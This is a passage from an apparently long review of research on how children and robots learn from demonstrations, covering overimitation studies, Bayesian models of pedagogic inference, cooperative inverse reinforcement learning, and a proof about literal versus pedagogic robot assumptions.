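That is what happened in the museum, where the experimenter knew all four functions and deliberately hid three. The children reasoned sensibly, but from the false premise that they had been shown everything. If the teacher had shown them all four, they would have lost little by exploring less. But even the best-informed teacher cannot demonstrate a function that nobody has discovered, so Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that letting children explore before teaching them could help.

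Children can also learn which teachers to distrust. In a 2014 study by Gweon and colleagues, 6- and 7-year-olds rated a teacher who showed one function of a toy lower when they knew the toy had other functions than when it had only one, even though the demonstration was the same. When the teacher who had left functions out later demonstrated a new toy, children explored it more broadly. In terms of the example, they had raised their estimate of how often this teacher leaves out a light.

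Later work suggests that exploration narrows because of the omission rather than because of teaching as such. In *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (2025), preschoolers again played with a toy that had four functions. Pedagogical signals led them to explore one target function more deeply, but they tried fewer actions and found fewer functions only when an adult had combined the instruction with a demonstration. This also helps to reconcile the museum results with those of Butler and Markman, whose 4-year-olds explored more after a communicative demonstration. Those children kept testing the property the experimenter had shown them, while the museum children searched less for properties they had not been shown.

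### Modelling how children interpret a demonstration

Ho and colleagues used their 2020 model to ask whether a switch from literal to pedagogic interpretation could explain results like these. In the blicket study, a literal learner assumes that the experimenter is tidying up, so putting the block on the paperclips looks like a mistake. Whether his hand slipped or he made a poor choice, the learner sees the paperclips stick and gains some evidence that blickets are magnetic, so the model treats the accidental and intentional versions alike. A pedagogic learner can explain the detour as the experimenter's attempt to show that blickets are magnetic, and evidence chosen for that purpose supports a firmer conclusion.

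The model's literal learner starts out believing that touching the lamp with one's head is unlikely to be the best way to light it. Seeing an adult with free hands do this strengthens the learner's belief in the method only slightly, since people sometimes act inefficiently. A pedagogic learner's belief rises further, because a teacher would not deliberately choose a misleading action. When the adult's hands are full, her head touch shows only that the lamp is worth lighting. Ostensive cues make the pedagogic learner more confident of this, and it then lights the lamp in the usual way, by hand.

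The model therefore predicts that ostensive cues increase head touches when the adult's hands are free and reduce them when her hands are full. The infants' head touches changed as predicted, rising from 29% to 65% when her hands were free and falling from 44% to 24% when they were full. But the evidence for the fall (two-sided Fisher p ≈ .29) is even weaker than the evidence for the rise.

A third study, by Hernik and Csibra (2015), measured how long infants looked at videos of an unfamiliar tool. In one series, the tool appeared to peel a banana placed under it. Infants later looked longer when the tool produced an unpeeled banana, which suggests that this surprised them. They did so through both sets of test trials if the original demonstration had been directed at them, but only through the first set if it had not. When the tool had changed nothing during the demonstration, addressing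 the infant had no such effect. Ho and colleagues' model reproduced this pattern because its pedagogic learner draws stronger conclusions from the same evidence, but when the tool does nothing, there is almost no conclusion to strengthen.

These models show that a change of interpretation can produce the results on its own. They are weaker evidence that children reason this way, because Ho and colleagues knew the findings in advance, built a separate model for each study and decided which groups to treat as literal learners. Other explanations could fit the same few comparisons.

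### Attention or a sense of being taught?

The main rival explanation is that eye contact and baby talk only catch infants' attention. In *Is ostension any more than attention?*, Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014) had an adult look into a 6-month-old's eyes, look down and shiver, or only look down before turning to an object. Infants followed her gaze after the eye contact and after the shiver, but not when she had only looked down. Szufnarowska and colleagues conclude that a central claim of natural pedagogy is false.

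Their result refutes the claim that infants follow gaze only after ostensive cues. It doesn't show that a shiver and a direct look lead infants to expect the same kind of information, because infants can follow someone's gaze without concluding anything about why the person is looking. The systematic review *Do the Eyes Have It?* found only a few studies that directly compared eye gaze with other ways of catching attention, and their results were inconsistent.

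The head-touch findings face similar challenges. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, argue that a clutched blanket may distract infants from the head touch. The original result reversed when the team changed how noticeable parts of the scene were. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants* (2017) found that infants could remember and copy the head touch, but found no evidence that they reasoned about why the adult had used her head.

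Paulus and colleagues proposed in 2011 that infants copy an action when the adult's posture resembles their own and the action has a visible effect, without reasoning about the adult's choice. Buttelmann and Zmyj replied in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* (2012) that the results behind this proposal have other explanations.

Király and colleagues answer both challenges with their 2013 data. The same blanket and posture had different effects depending on whether the adult addressed the infant, and infants watched for about as long in every condition. Of the 28 infants who copied the head touch in the first experiment, only 3 began with the forehead, and others used the mouth, nose or cheek, so they did not seem to be copying the adult's movement automatically. This is a reasonable reply to the idea of automatic copying but a weaker one to the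 attention account, because infants can watch a scene for equally long and still take in different parts of it.

Attention explains the toy experiments less well. Children in the interrupted and pedagogical conditions received identical cues up to the end of the demonstration, yet the interrupted group found nearly twice as many other functions. The evidence that a learner considers the teacher's situation is therefore much stronger for preschoolers than for infants, who may respond to ostensive cues long before they can reason about them.

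The psychologist Cecilia Heyes made a broader criticism in 2016, arguing that general processes of attention and learning, together with experience of other people, could produce infants' responses to ostensive cues, so there is no need to assume an inherited adaptation for being taught. Supporters of natural pedagogy hypothesise, as *Communicative mind-reading in preverbal infants* describes, that humans evolved a special readiness to recognise certain actions as ostensive.

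Evidence from different societies does not settle this disagreement. Researchers replicated the original gaze-following result with 5- to 7-month-olds in Vanuatu, so it does not depend entirely on Western parenting. *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* reports that even some 2- and 3-year-olds used natural pedagogy with infants. But people everywhere look at babies and talk to them, so a learned skill could be as widespread as an inherited one.

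The same paper suggests that teaching's tendency to reduce exploration may help explain why it is rare after infancy among hunter-gatherers, who need to be flexible and independent. Children in those groups may have less reason to assume that a helpful adult's demonstration shows everything worth knowing. Most of the children in the museum study were white and middle-class, and their tendency to make this assumption may come partly from how adults had taught them.

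## Why do children copy actions that do nothing?

Pressing a lamp with the forehead is an odd way to light it, but it works. Slightly older children also copy steps that achieve nothing, such as poking a stick into a hole that leads nowhere. Lyons, Young and Keil named this habit overimitation in *The hidden structure of overimitation* (2007). *'Over-imitation'*, a review by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues of 54 studies published between 2005 and 2018, limits the term to cases where the learner can see that the step is unnecessary. If a machine's workings are hidden, an unexplained step might matter, so copying it is sensible.

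### A hole that leads nowhere

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, built two plastic boxes, one clear and one opaque but otherwise identical. Each had a hole in the top covered by a bolt and a hole in the front covered by a door. A demonstrator removed the bolt, pushed a stick into the top hole, then opened the door and used the stick to pull out a reward. The top hole led only to a barrier, which was visible in the clear box.

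Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda watched three demonstrations before their first attempt. Those that began with the opaque box made a median of 59% of their stick insertions in the useless top hole, but only 6% when they moved on to the clear box. Sixteen children aged 3 and 4 copied the useless steps with both boxes, even though the experimenter told each child to do whatever seemed necessary to get the reward and then left the room. She did this because children in a pilot study had told her that the game was about copying her.

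The chimpanzees could imitate too. They copied the useless steps when they couldn't see inside the box, and they tended to open the door the way the demonstrator did. In *Emulation, imitation, over-imitation and the scope of culture for child and chimpanzee*, Whiten, McGuigan and colleagues (2009) question the older view that children imitate while chimpanzees only reproduce results. The species differed in how they acted once they could see that a step was useless.

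### Do children believe the step works?

Lyons and colleagues proposed that when children see an adult act deliberately on an unfamiliar object, they automatically assume that each action is part of how it works. This assumption would usually be useful, because adults rarely do pointless things with tools and the workings of many devices are hidden. The copying would also be hard to suppress, since a child who believes a step is necessary has no reason to leave it out.

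To test this, an experimenter first trained 63 children aged 3 to 5 to spot useless steps. He took toy dinosaurs out of familiar containers, for example by tapping a jar with a feather and then unscrewing the lid, and praised children who said that the feather was silly. He then used both useful and useless steps to get a toy turtle out of a new, largely transparent object, and left the child to get it "however you want". Depending on the object, the odds of operating the useless mechanism were 5 to 147 times as high for these children as for children who had seen no demonstration.

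The experimenter later announced that the study was over and asked the children to check, as a favour, whether his assistant had put the turtles back. Many still carried out the useless steps. He warned another 29 children that he might do something "silly and extra" and told them to leave it out. Lyons and colleagues conclude that this warning did not reduce copying, because the difference from the first group was not significant. But for one of the two objects, the comparison gives p ≈ .10 with only 53 children, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

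Children stopped copying when the useless step plainly could not work. In a further experiment from 2007, described by Hoehl and colleagues, the adult performed the useless step on a second container. Five-year-olds copied it if a bridge joined that container to the one with the reward. If a gap separated the two containers, they performed it no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. This is good evidence that beliefs about causes matter, because a child who only wanted to please the adult would have had equal reason to copy in both cases.

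When the adult turned a cage using an awkward handle, 78% of the children who copied the useless turn chose an easier grip. They seem to have thought that the turn was necessary but the awkward grip was not.

Other children copy steps they do not think are useful. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, used familiar objects that required little reasoning about causes, but 62% of the children still copied an unnecessary action at least once. Afterwards, the children who had copied the action rated it as sillier than those who had not. McGuigan and Robertson (2015) found that children about as old as those in the turtle study switched to the efficient method once the experiment was supposedly over.

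Mistaken beliefs still seem to contribute. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* (2021) reports that children copied more when the adult used the same tool for the useless and useful steps, which makes the two kinds of step easier to confuse.

### Copying more with age

Overimitation usually increases with age, whereas a mere beginner's mistake should fade as children learn how things work. According to Hoehl and colleagues, 23-month-olds copied almost none of the useless steps on the clear box, preschoolers copied many, and adults copied nearly all.

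This increase may partly reflect a growing ability to copy. Speidel, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) conclude that basic cognitive processes, as well as social factors, limit how faithfully preschoolers copy. The age trend also depends on the task, since 5-year-olds copied fewer useless steps than 3-year-olds did when the steps belonged to a familiar routine such as making a sandwich.

Adults also overimitate outside the laboratory. In *Social Learning in the Real-World* (Whiten et al., 2016), children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment watched a stranger operate a puzzle box, and both groups copied the useless steps. Copying can therefore occur without an experimenter to please, and it is not limited to people who know little about how objects work.

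### Fitting in and following rules

Over and Carpenter (2013) argue that people have social reasons to copy one another because they depend on their group. For example, copying how someone does something can express liking or a wish to belong. Hoehl and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Nielsen and Blank in which children saw one adult open a container with useless steps and another open it without them. One adult then left, and the other handed the container to the child. Children included the useless steps if the adult who had used them stayed, but left them out if the efficient adult stayed. All the children had seen the short method work, so mistaken beliefs about the container can't easily explain the difference.

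*Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021) found that children copied prosocial and antisocial models equally at first, and preferred the prosocial ones only once they knew that the task had more than one solution. Affiliation alone doesn't seem to explain this, since it predicts that children would prefer to copy people they like from the start. The results suggest that social preferences matter more when children know they have a choice.

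Affiliation also doesn't explain why children correct other people. In experiments by Keupp and colleagues, which Hoehl and colleagues review, children criticised a puppet for leaving out an unnecessary step, especially when an adult had presented the activity as a custom. Keupp and colleagues argue that children may see the activity as "tap the box, open it and take the prize" instead of "get the prize". On this view, someone who skips the tap gets the prize but does the activity incorrectly.

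This would explain why children also copy unnecessary actions that an adult performs after reaching the goal. It also fits the finding that children copied a step less often if it made the experimenter lose something valuable, because a rule against harming others then conflicted with the rule about how to do the activity.

If children are learning local rules, how much they copy should vary between societies. Researchers have found overimitation in Bushman communities in South Africa, among Aboriginal Australians, and in Japan and Vanuatu. Children in Vanuatu and the United States both copied at high rates when adults presented an action as a convention, but when adults presented it as a practical task, children in Vanuatu copied more than those in the United States.

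The Aka, hunter-gatherers in the Central African Republic, are an exception. Aka children aged 4 to 7 hardly overimitated, while Aka adults overimitated about as much as Western adults. Hewlett, Berl and Roulette suggest that differences in child-rearing and social hierarchy may explain such patterns. But so few societies have been studied that it is hard to separate these influences from others, such as how familiar children are with puzzle boxes and researchers.

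### Someone who knows how the toy works

A child may also copy a step because the demonstrator seems to know that it matters. In *Children's imitation of causal action sequences*, Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011) tested this with a toy that played music. In the first experiment, the experimenter told 81 children, mostly aged 3 to 5, that she did not know how to make the toy play. She tried five sequences of three actions, each twice, while a hidden remote control determined when the music played.

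The children were in three groups of 27. In the first group, one sequence always started the music and two others failed. In the second, music followed three sequences that ended in "pull, shake", including "squish, pull, shake" and "flip, pull, shake". It did not follow two sequences that ended in "shake" without "pull" before it, so "pull, shake" might be enough to start the music. The third group saw the same actions as the second, but every sequence worked, so "shake" might be enough by itself.

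For the second experiment, another 27 children saw the same actions and results as the second group. This time, the experimenter said that she would show them how her toy worked, including some things that made it play music and some that did not. Buchsbaum and colleagues recorded what each child did first:

| Evidence and demonstrator | Whole successful sequence | Last two actions only | Last action only | Something else |
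|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sequence works, ignorant demonstrator | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Last two actions may be enough, ignorant demonstrator | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Last action may be enough, ignorant demonstrator | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Last two actions may be enough, teacher | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

Children did not copy everything regardless of the evidence. Seven in the second group performed only the last two actions, a sequence they had never seen by itself. None of the children with a teacher did this, although they saw the same results.

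Buchsbaum and colleagues explain both findings with a Bayesian model. For the second group, either "pull, shake" is enough or the three successful sequences work for separate reasons. Both explanations fit everything the children saw, so which one they choose depends on what they expected beforehand. The model assumes a learner who expects few separate causes, which favours the short sequence, but who also expects adults not to perform pointless actions, which favours the longer ones.

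With the settings that best fitted the first experiment, the model gives a 79% probability that the short sequence works. In the model, some of the longer sequences could also be causes, and children choose at random among the causes they have in mind. The model therefore predicts that children are about equally likely to perform a whole sequence or the short one, which is close to the observed split of 10 to 7.

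To represent a teacher, the model adds a term for how the demonstrator chooses actions:

P(cause | action, result) ∝ P(result | cause, action) × P(action | cause) × P(cause)

A demonstrator who doesn't know the true cause cannot choose actions based on it, so the middle term is the same for every cause and doesn't affect the child's inference. A teacher knows the cause and can choose actions that help the child infer it.

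Suppose a child starts out thinking it equally likely that two actions are enough or that three are needed. The child also assumes that if two were enough, a teacher who knew this would show only those two in half of her successful demonstrations. The teacher then gives three successful demonstrations, each with three actions. The chance of this is 1/8 if two actions are enough and 1 if three are needed, so the child's belief that two are enough falls from 1/2 to (1/8) / (1/8 + 1) = 1/9. The child treats the third action as necessary because the teacher included it, whereas children in the museum experiment by Bonawitz and colleagues treated what the teacher left out as unimportant.

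This calculation assumes that the child expects teachers to concentrate on methods that work, and so to be more likely to show the short sequence if it worked. But this teacher had promised to show some failures, and showing the short sequence fail would also be useful, because it would prove that the first action was necessary. If she would have been equally likely to try the short sequence whether or not it worked, the child can infer nothing from its absence.

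The experimental evidence also has limits. Among children who performed either a successful whole sequence or just the last two actions, having a teacher significantly affected which they performed (p < .01). But the increase in whole sequences, from 10 to 14 out of 27, could easily be due to chance on its own (p ≈ .41). The clearer change is that no child with a teacher performed just the last two actions. Nearly half of the children with a teacher did something else, which the model does not predict.

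The teacher and the ignorant demonstrator also appeared in separate experiments and differed in both knowledge and stated intention to teach, so the results cannot show which difference mattered. In the second experiment, the model's predictions correlated with the children's choices at 0.99 with its settings unchanged, but a high correlation is easy to achieve with so few categories.

### Copying someone who is not teaching

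Other findings make sense if children consider whether someone is teaching them. In a 2014 experiment that Hoehl and colleagues describe, 5-year-olds learned a way to get a reward that included useless steps from an adult who addressed them. A second adult then got the reward without those steps. The children adopted the shorter method if the second adult also addressed them, but kept using the longer one if that adult ignored them. They may have thought someone teaching them would have a reason for including the extra steps, while the person who ignored them might have just taken a shortcut.

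But when children had seen only the first adult, they copied the useless steps about as often whether or not that adult had addressed them. This is hard to explain if children copy because they think they are being taught, as is their copying of strangers in everyday settings. In another experiment, 5-year-olds watched videos of an adult or a child who claimed either to know a task or not to know it. They copied more useless actions from the adult, but the claim of knowledge made no significant difference. Buchsbaum and colleagues may have found a larger effect because the children in their study had already seen evidence suggesting that a shorter sequence would work, so the teacher's knowledge could influence a close decision.

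A literal learner can also overimitate, provided it assumes that adults rarely waste effort. The model of Buchsbaum and colleagues includes this assumption even when the demonstrator is ignorant, and that assumption is enough to make the learner copy the whole sequence about half the time. A child who copies a useless step may therefore be assuming only that the adult had a reason for it.

Teaching is harder to separate from norms, because an adult can teach a custom as well as a technique. A child who expects to learn a custom has good reason to copy a tap on the box even after the prize is out. But children can also infer customs by watching people who are not teaching. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need an experiment that varies both whether the demonstrator is teaching and whether the action is a custom.

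## What does a learner gain by assuming it is being taught?

A child who expects every step of a demonstration to matter will sometimes copy a useless one. The argument for assuming one is being taught, despite this risk, is that a learner who is right can learn more from the same demonstration than a learner who doesn't assume it. To measure this gain, researchers have to separate it from the benefit of having a teacher, because a teacher's demonstrations also help learners who don't assume they are being taught.

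In the park example, the learner's average chance of being right is 67% when the walker and learner are both literal. It rises to 75% when the walker teaches but the learner still reasons literally, and to 80% at the first level of teaching, where the learner also assumes it is being taught. The learner's assumption therefore adds only five percentage points.

### A payoff that only one player knows

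A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. Watching also won't show the robot which cupboard holds the spare coffee, because someone making coffee efficiently has no reason to open it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) addresses both problems by treating learning as a game between a person and a robot.

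In this game, known as CIRL, the person and the robot both see the state of the world and each other's actions. They receive the same reward, but only the person knows the parameter θ that determines it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates them as the person acts. A robot that knows what the person wants earns more reward for both of them, so the person has a reason to teach even without a separate reward for teaching.

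In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person first makes two items in any combination, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are worth slightly more. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. A literal robot infers only that θ is below 0.5, estimates it as the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the expert instead makes one of each item, worth 1.00, the robot infers that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The expert's own output is worth 0.02 less, but the robot's is worth 4.1 more.

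The person should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554), whereas an expert would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to prove that expert behaviour is not always the best demonstration for a robot that expects it. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break the assumption that ordinary IRL relies on.

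This is a good reason to doubt the literal assumption, but in this example the robot has no reason to act differently. A pedagogic robot that sees one of each would infer that θ lies between 0.446 and 0.554, and it would make 50 of each, just as a literal robot would. The whole gain comes from the person's choice. Averaged over all values of θ, the pair's expected reward rises only from 69 to about 69.27, because teaching matters only when the two items are almost equally valuable.

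The paper's navigation experiment also varies only the teacher. Simulated demonstrators steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then acted alone from a random starting point. The expert went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The instructive demonstrator gave up some reward to visit several good areas, in proportion to how much the robot should learn to value each.

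Across 500 random reward functions with either three or ten features, the instructive demonstrations led to significantly better results on all three measures (p < .0001). The size of the improvement appears only in a plot. The robot used Maximum-Entropy IRL, a standard literal method, throughout.

The literal robot was easiest to teach when it assumed a moderate amount of noise in the demonstrator's behaviour. If it assumed the behaviour was random, it learned nothing from a demonstration. If it assumed the behaviour was perfect, many reward functions predicted the same path, so the teacher had no way to distinguish them. A designer can therefore make a literal learner easier to teach without having it assume it is being taught.

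### When waiting is informative

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, built a robot that does expect teaching. ("Value alignment" here means making a robot's objectives match those of its user.) They combined CIRL with the kind of mutual reasoning that Shafto and colleagues had modelled, and allowed the person to make mistakes:

P(person does a | θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(a; θ))

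robot's new belief in θ ∝ P(person does a | θ) × robot's old belief in θ

Q is the total reward the pair can expect if the person takes action a. It depends on what the robot will believe afterwards, since the robot acts on that belief. The person therefore prefers informative actions, and the robot accounts for this when it interprets them. A higher β means the person makes fewer mistakes.

The robot's interpretation affects Q and Q affects the interpretation, so Fisac and colleagues solve the two formulas together, starting from the last step of the task and working backwards. The person in their model values the robot's understanding only as far as it improves the result, whereas the demonstrator in the 2018 model of Ho and colleagues values the observer's understanding for its own sake. Fisac and colleagues' model therefore predicts no teaching when a misunderstanding would do no harm.

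Fisac and colleagues tested the idea with simulated cooks. In one scenario, the person wants soup but the robot believes they want salad. On the second turn, the person waits instead of adding spinach. A literal robot assumes people act as if it already knew the recipe, so waiting could mean the person is leaving the spinach to the robot. It continues to believe they want salad. The pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach to make this clear, and it switches to soup.

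The person acts the same way in both versions, so the success comes entirely from how the learner interprets those actions. A pedagogic learner can learn from what a person chose not to do, as the children did with the squeaking toy, and the person can rely on the learner to notice the omission.

With four recipes, the paper compares pairs that teach and expect teaching with pairs that do neither:

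| Simulated person | Neither teaches nor expects teaching | Person teaches and robot expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Very noisy (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Less noisy (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| Fairly reliable (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| Makes no mistakes | 71% | 100% |

These are the chances of cooking the right meal. The rise from 46% to 97% is impressive, but both the person and the robot changed, so the table doesn't show the effect of either change alone.

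The robot must also interpret the signals as the person intends. More than one code can work equally well, as with the scheme for dogs and bicycles, and Fisac and colleagues point out that both players must use the same one. In a simulation, a single calculation can give both players the same code, but a real person and robot would have to arrive at a shared code another way.

### Separating the teacher from the learner

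*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) made larger games solvable and then varied the person and the robot separately.

Earlier methods had to consider every rule that the person might follow, where a rule gives one action for each possible θ. With two ingredients, the person has three possible actions, which are to add either ingredient or do nothing. If θ can be any of six recipes, there are 3⁶ = 729 rules at each step, and the planner has to combine each one with each of the robot's three actions.

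Malik and colleagues noticed that most of this work is unnecessary. The person knows θ and everything the robot knows, so once the planner has a plan for the robot, it can calculate the person's best action for each recipe. The planner then chooses among three robot actions instead of 2,187 combinations. With three recipes, computing time fell from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. With four or more recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one took less than half a second even with six. The method also works with people who make mistakes, as long as the planner can predict their choices from the value of each action.

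In one of the games, a sandwich needs two portions of bread and one of meat, while tomato soup needs one portion of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The robot starts with meat. A literal person picks at random among the ingredients in their recipe, so adding bread only lowers the robot's belief in soup from 50% to 40%. In the CIRL solution, a person who wants soup adds tomatoes and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Waiting would waste time if the person were cooking alone, but here it lets the robot infer that they want a sandwich. The CIRL pairs always made the right recipe, while the literal pairs failed up to half the time.

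Malik and colleagues then paired simulated people with robots trained to expect different behaviour, using three ingredients and four recipes. The table gives the percentage of meals that each pair prepared correctly:

| Person's actual behaviour | Literal robot expecting no mistakes | Literal robot expecting noise | Pedagogic robot expecting no mistakes | Pedagogic robot expecting noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
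| Teaches, no mistakes | 100 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Teaches, noisy | 97 | 75 | 96 | 97 |
| Does not teach, no mistakes | 70 | 67 | 74 | 69 |
| Does not teach, noisy | 38 | 48 | 36 | 41 |

Most of the gain comes from the person's teaching. With a literal robot that expects no mistakes, teaching raises success from 70% to 100% if the person is reliable and from 38% to 97% if the person is noisy. Making that robot pedagogic adds no further gain.

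The comparison is much more favourable to the pedagogic robot if the literal robot expects noise. With a teacher, that literal robot succeeds only 75% of the time, compared with 97% to 100% for a pedagogic robot that also expects noise, probably because the literal robot dismisses some of the teacher's deliberate signals as possible mistakes. Because IRL methods usually allow for noise in practice, this gap of more than 20 percentage points is the best evidence from these simulations for assuming a teacher. It applies only when the person is teaching, and the bottom two rows show no consistent advantage.

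Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with twelve people. Each participant cooked with two virtual robots, one trained with CIRL and one with ordinary IRL. Participants had two steps to finish a recipe and could not succeed without the robot's help. The experimenters told them which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer" that would learn by watching.

The robots did not differ significantly in overall success (p = .08). The CIRL robot did significantly better with five possible recipes, but no better with two, three or four. The five-recipe comparison used only 12 games per robot. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the CIRL robot, although describing it as a student may have influenced them.

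Many participants said they behaved similarly with both robots. One described choosing ingredients to rule out wrong recipes as quickly as possible. If participants did behave the same way with both, the pedagogic robot's advantage came from interpreting their actions better. But the labels gave participants a reason to treat the robots differently, and ten participants had technical backgrounds, so the pilot cannot establish this explanation.

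Later studies have moved to more complex tasks. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains an assistant for assistance games, as researchers now often call games like CIRL. In its human study, 16 people built the same structure in the video game Minecraft four times: alone, with an assistant trained to imitate, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an expert human player. The researchers told them nothing about the assistants, which avoids the problem with labels in the earlier pilot. This design can show which assistant helps most, but not how much an assistant gains by expecting to be taught, because the two trained assistants differ in more than how they interpret the person's actions.

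### A robot that checks its own demonstrations

*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) also compared all four pairings of teacher and learner. Both were simulated robot arms that moved three blocks, with 35 possible goals. Suppose a red and a green block are close together and the teacher wants to show "blue next to green". The teacher can avoid ambiguity by moving the green block to the blue one, because moving the blue block to the green one would also bring it close to red.

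The pedagogic teacher learned to do this by calculating, after it reached a goal, which goal an observer would infer from its movements. It received an extra reward if the inferred goal was correct. In a test with pairs of easily confused goals, its demonstrations were ambiguous 9% of the time, compared with 64% for an ordinary teacher.

The improved learner used the same check on its own movements. The table shows how often each learner correctly inferred the teacher's goal:

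| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher, ordinary learner | 31% | 75% |
| Ordinary teacher, self-checking learner | 61% | 76% |
| Pedagogic teacher, ordinary learner | 50% | 80% |
| Pedagogic teacher, self-checking learner | 69% | 85% |

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues scored pairs of teachers and learners by multiplying the share of goals the learner inferred by the share it could reach. With 100 demonstrations per goal, the score rose from 0.15 for the ordinary pair to 0.62 for the improved pair, and changing the learner helped more than changing the teacher. With 1,000 demonstrations, the score rose only from 0.70 to 0.82.

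Caselles-Dupré and colleagues call the self-checking learner "pragmatic", but it does not assume it is being taught. It has no model of the teacher's intentions, and interprets each demonstration by working out which goal would have led it to move that way itself. Its advantage with 100 demonstrations was larger with the ordinary teacher (30 percentage points) than with the pedagogic one (20 points). The learner seems to have gained from making its own behaviour differ more clearly between goals, which gave it a better standard for judging the teacher's.

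The result is still useful to engineers, since a robot can improve its interpretation of demonstrations even if it doesn't know whether anyone is teaching it. But the learner had a lot of help in training. Even the smaller number of demonstrations came to 3,500 across all the goals, and the teacher told the learner whether each guess was right.

### Telling people that they are being taught

In all these simulations, the researchers chose how the demonstrator behaved and how the learner interpreted that behaviour. In their 2020 paper, Ho and colleagues tested human learners with human demonstrations, using the paths from the coloured-tile and jumper tasks. They varied whether the demonstrator had been showing how to do the task or just doing it, and separately varied which of these the observers believed.

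For the coloured tiles, they used all 464 paths, eight from each of 58 people. According to Ho and colleagues' first report of the experiment, in 2018, two people watched each path under each of two instructions, for a total of 1,856 observers. Half read that their partner knew someone was watching and was trying to show them which colours were safe. The other half read nothing about the partner's intentions. Each observer saw one animated path, judged whether each of the three colours was safe or dangerous, and gained or lost 5 cents per answer.

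Watching a path from the Show condition multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5 (p < .001). Reading instructions that said the partner was trying to teach multiplied them by 1.14 (p < .05). For someone who would otherwise be right 75% of the time, a Show path would raise accuracy to about 82%, and the instructions to about 77%. The estimate for the instructions is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from barely above 1 to about 1.3.

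The two effects did not interact significantly (p = .52). A pedagogic learner should gain most when the demonstrator is actually teaching, and the estimates are in that direction. The instruction multiplied the odds by about 1.19 for Show paths and 1.09 for Do paths, but the experiment was not precise enough to tell whether this difference is real.

The instruction raised observers' confidence by 3.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and a Show path raised it by 3.3. Believing that someone was teaching therefore raised confidence about as much as actually watching a teacher did. But it improved observers' answers much less, so some of the added confidence may have been unjustified.

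This experiment may underestimate what people gain from assuming they are being taught. The observers who read nothing about intentions still knew they were watching a "partner" to answer questions, and some probably guessed that the partner was trying to help. If so, the instruction added little to what people already assumed. A stricter comparison would use observers who are told that the demonstrator did not know anyone would watch.

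In the jumper task, 320 people each watched one demonstrator play 16 rounds and judged whether the jumpers were strong or weak. A Show demonstration again helped, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 2.31 according to Ho and colleagues, although their printed coefficient implies 2.46. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to teach had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = .90) or confidence.

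The jumper result is consistent with the small benefit in the coloured-tile task, because its confidence interval, about 0.8 to 1.2, includes 1.14. Ho and colleagues suggest that the observers had less room to benefit from interpretation because they chose between only two possibilities instead of eight and the demonstrations were already effective. Their simulated observers also gained almost nothing from pedagogic interpretation in this task.

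Their model of the demonstrator suggests another reason. It assumes that people demonstrating a task choose actions that a literal observer will understand. The better they do this, the less a pedagogic observer has to infer. How the learner interprets the demonstration should matter more when the teacher relies on the learner to notice an omission, for example that the person in Fisac and colleagues' kitchen scenario did not add spinach.

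## Which wrong assumption costs more in theory?

A robot can benefit from assuming that a person is teaching it only if the person is. It can mistake a teacher for someone who is just doing the task, or the reverse, and its designer may not know which error is more likely. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked which assumption is safer. They proved a ranking that covers every task in which the person and the robot share a payoff, and concluded that the literal assumption, that the person is just doing the task, is more robust.

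### The ranking and its proof

In a common-payoff game, both players receive the same score. One example is CIRL, the game between a person who knows the reward function and a robot that doesn't. The score can be the reward the robot later earns or the accuracy of its inference.

Let U(H, R) be the expected score when the person behaves as H and the robot responds as R. H₀ and R₀ are the literal person and the literal robot, and H₁ and R₁ are the pedagogic ones. The ranking is:

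U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

A teacher with a pedagogic robot does best, followed by a teacher with a literal robot, then a literal person with a literal robot, and finally a literal person with a pedagogic robot.

The proof has two premises. One is that each robot makes the best possible response to the kind of person it expects. The other is that the teacher does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person would. The teacher can be far from perfect, as long as teaching doesn't make things worse. Each inequality then takes one line:

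- R₁ is the best response to a teacher, so R₀ cannot do better with a teacher.
- With R₀, the teacher does at least as well as the literal person.
- R₀ is the best response to a literal person, so R₁ cannot do better with a literal person.

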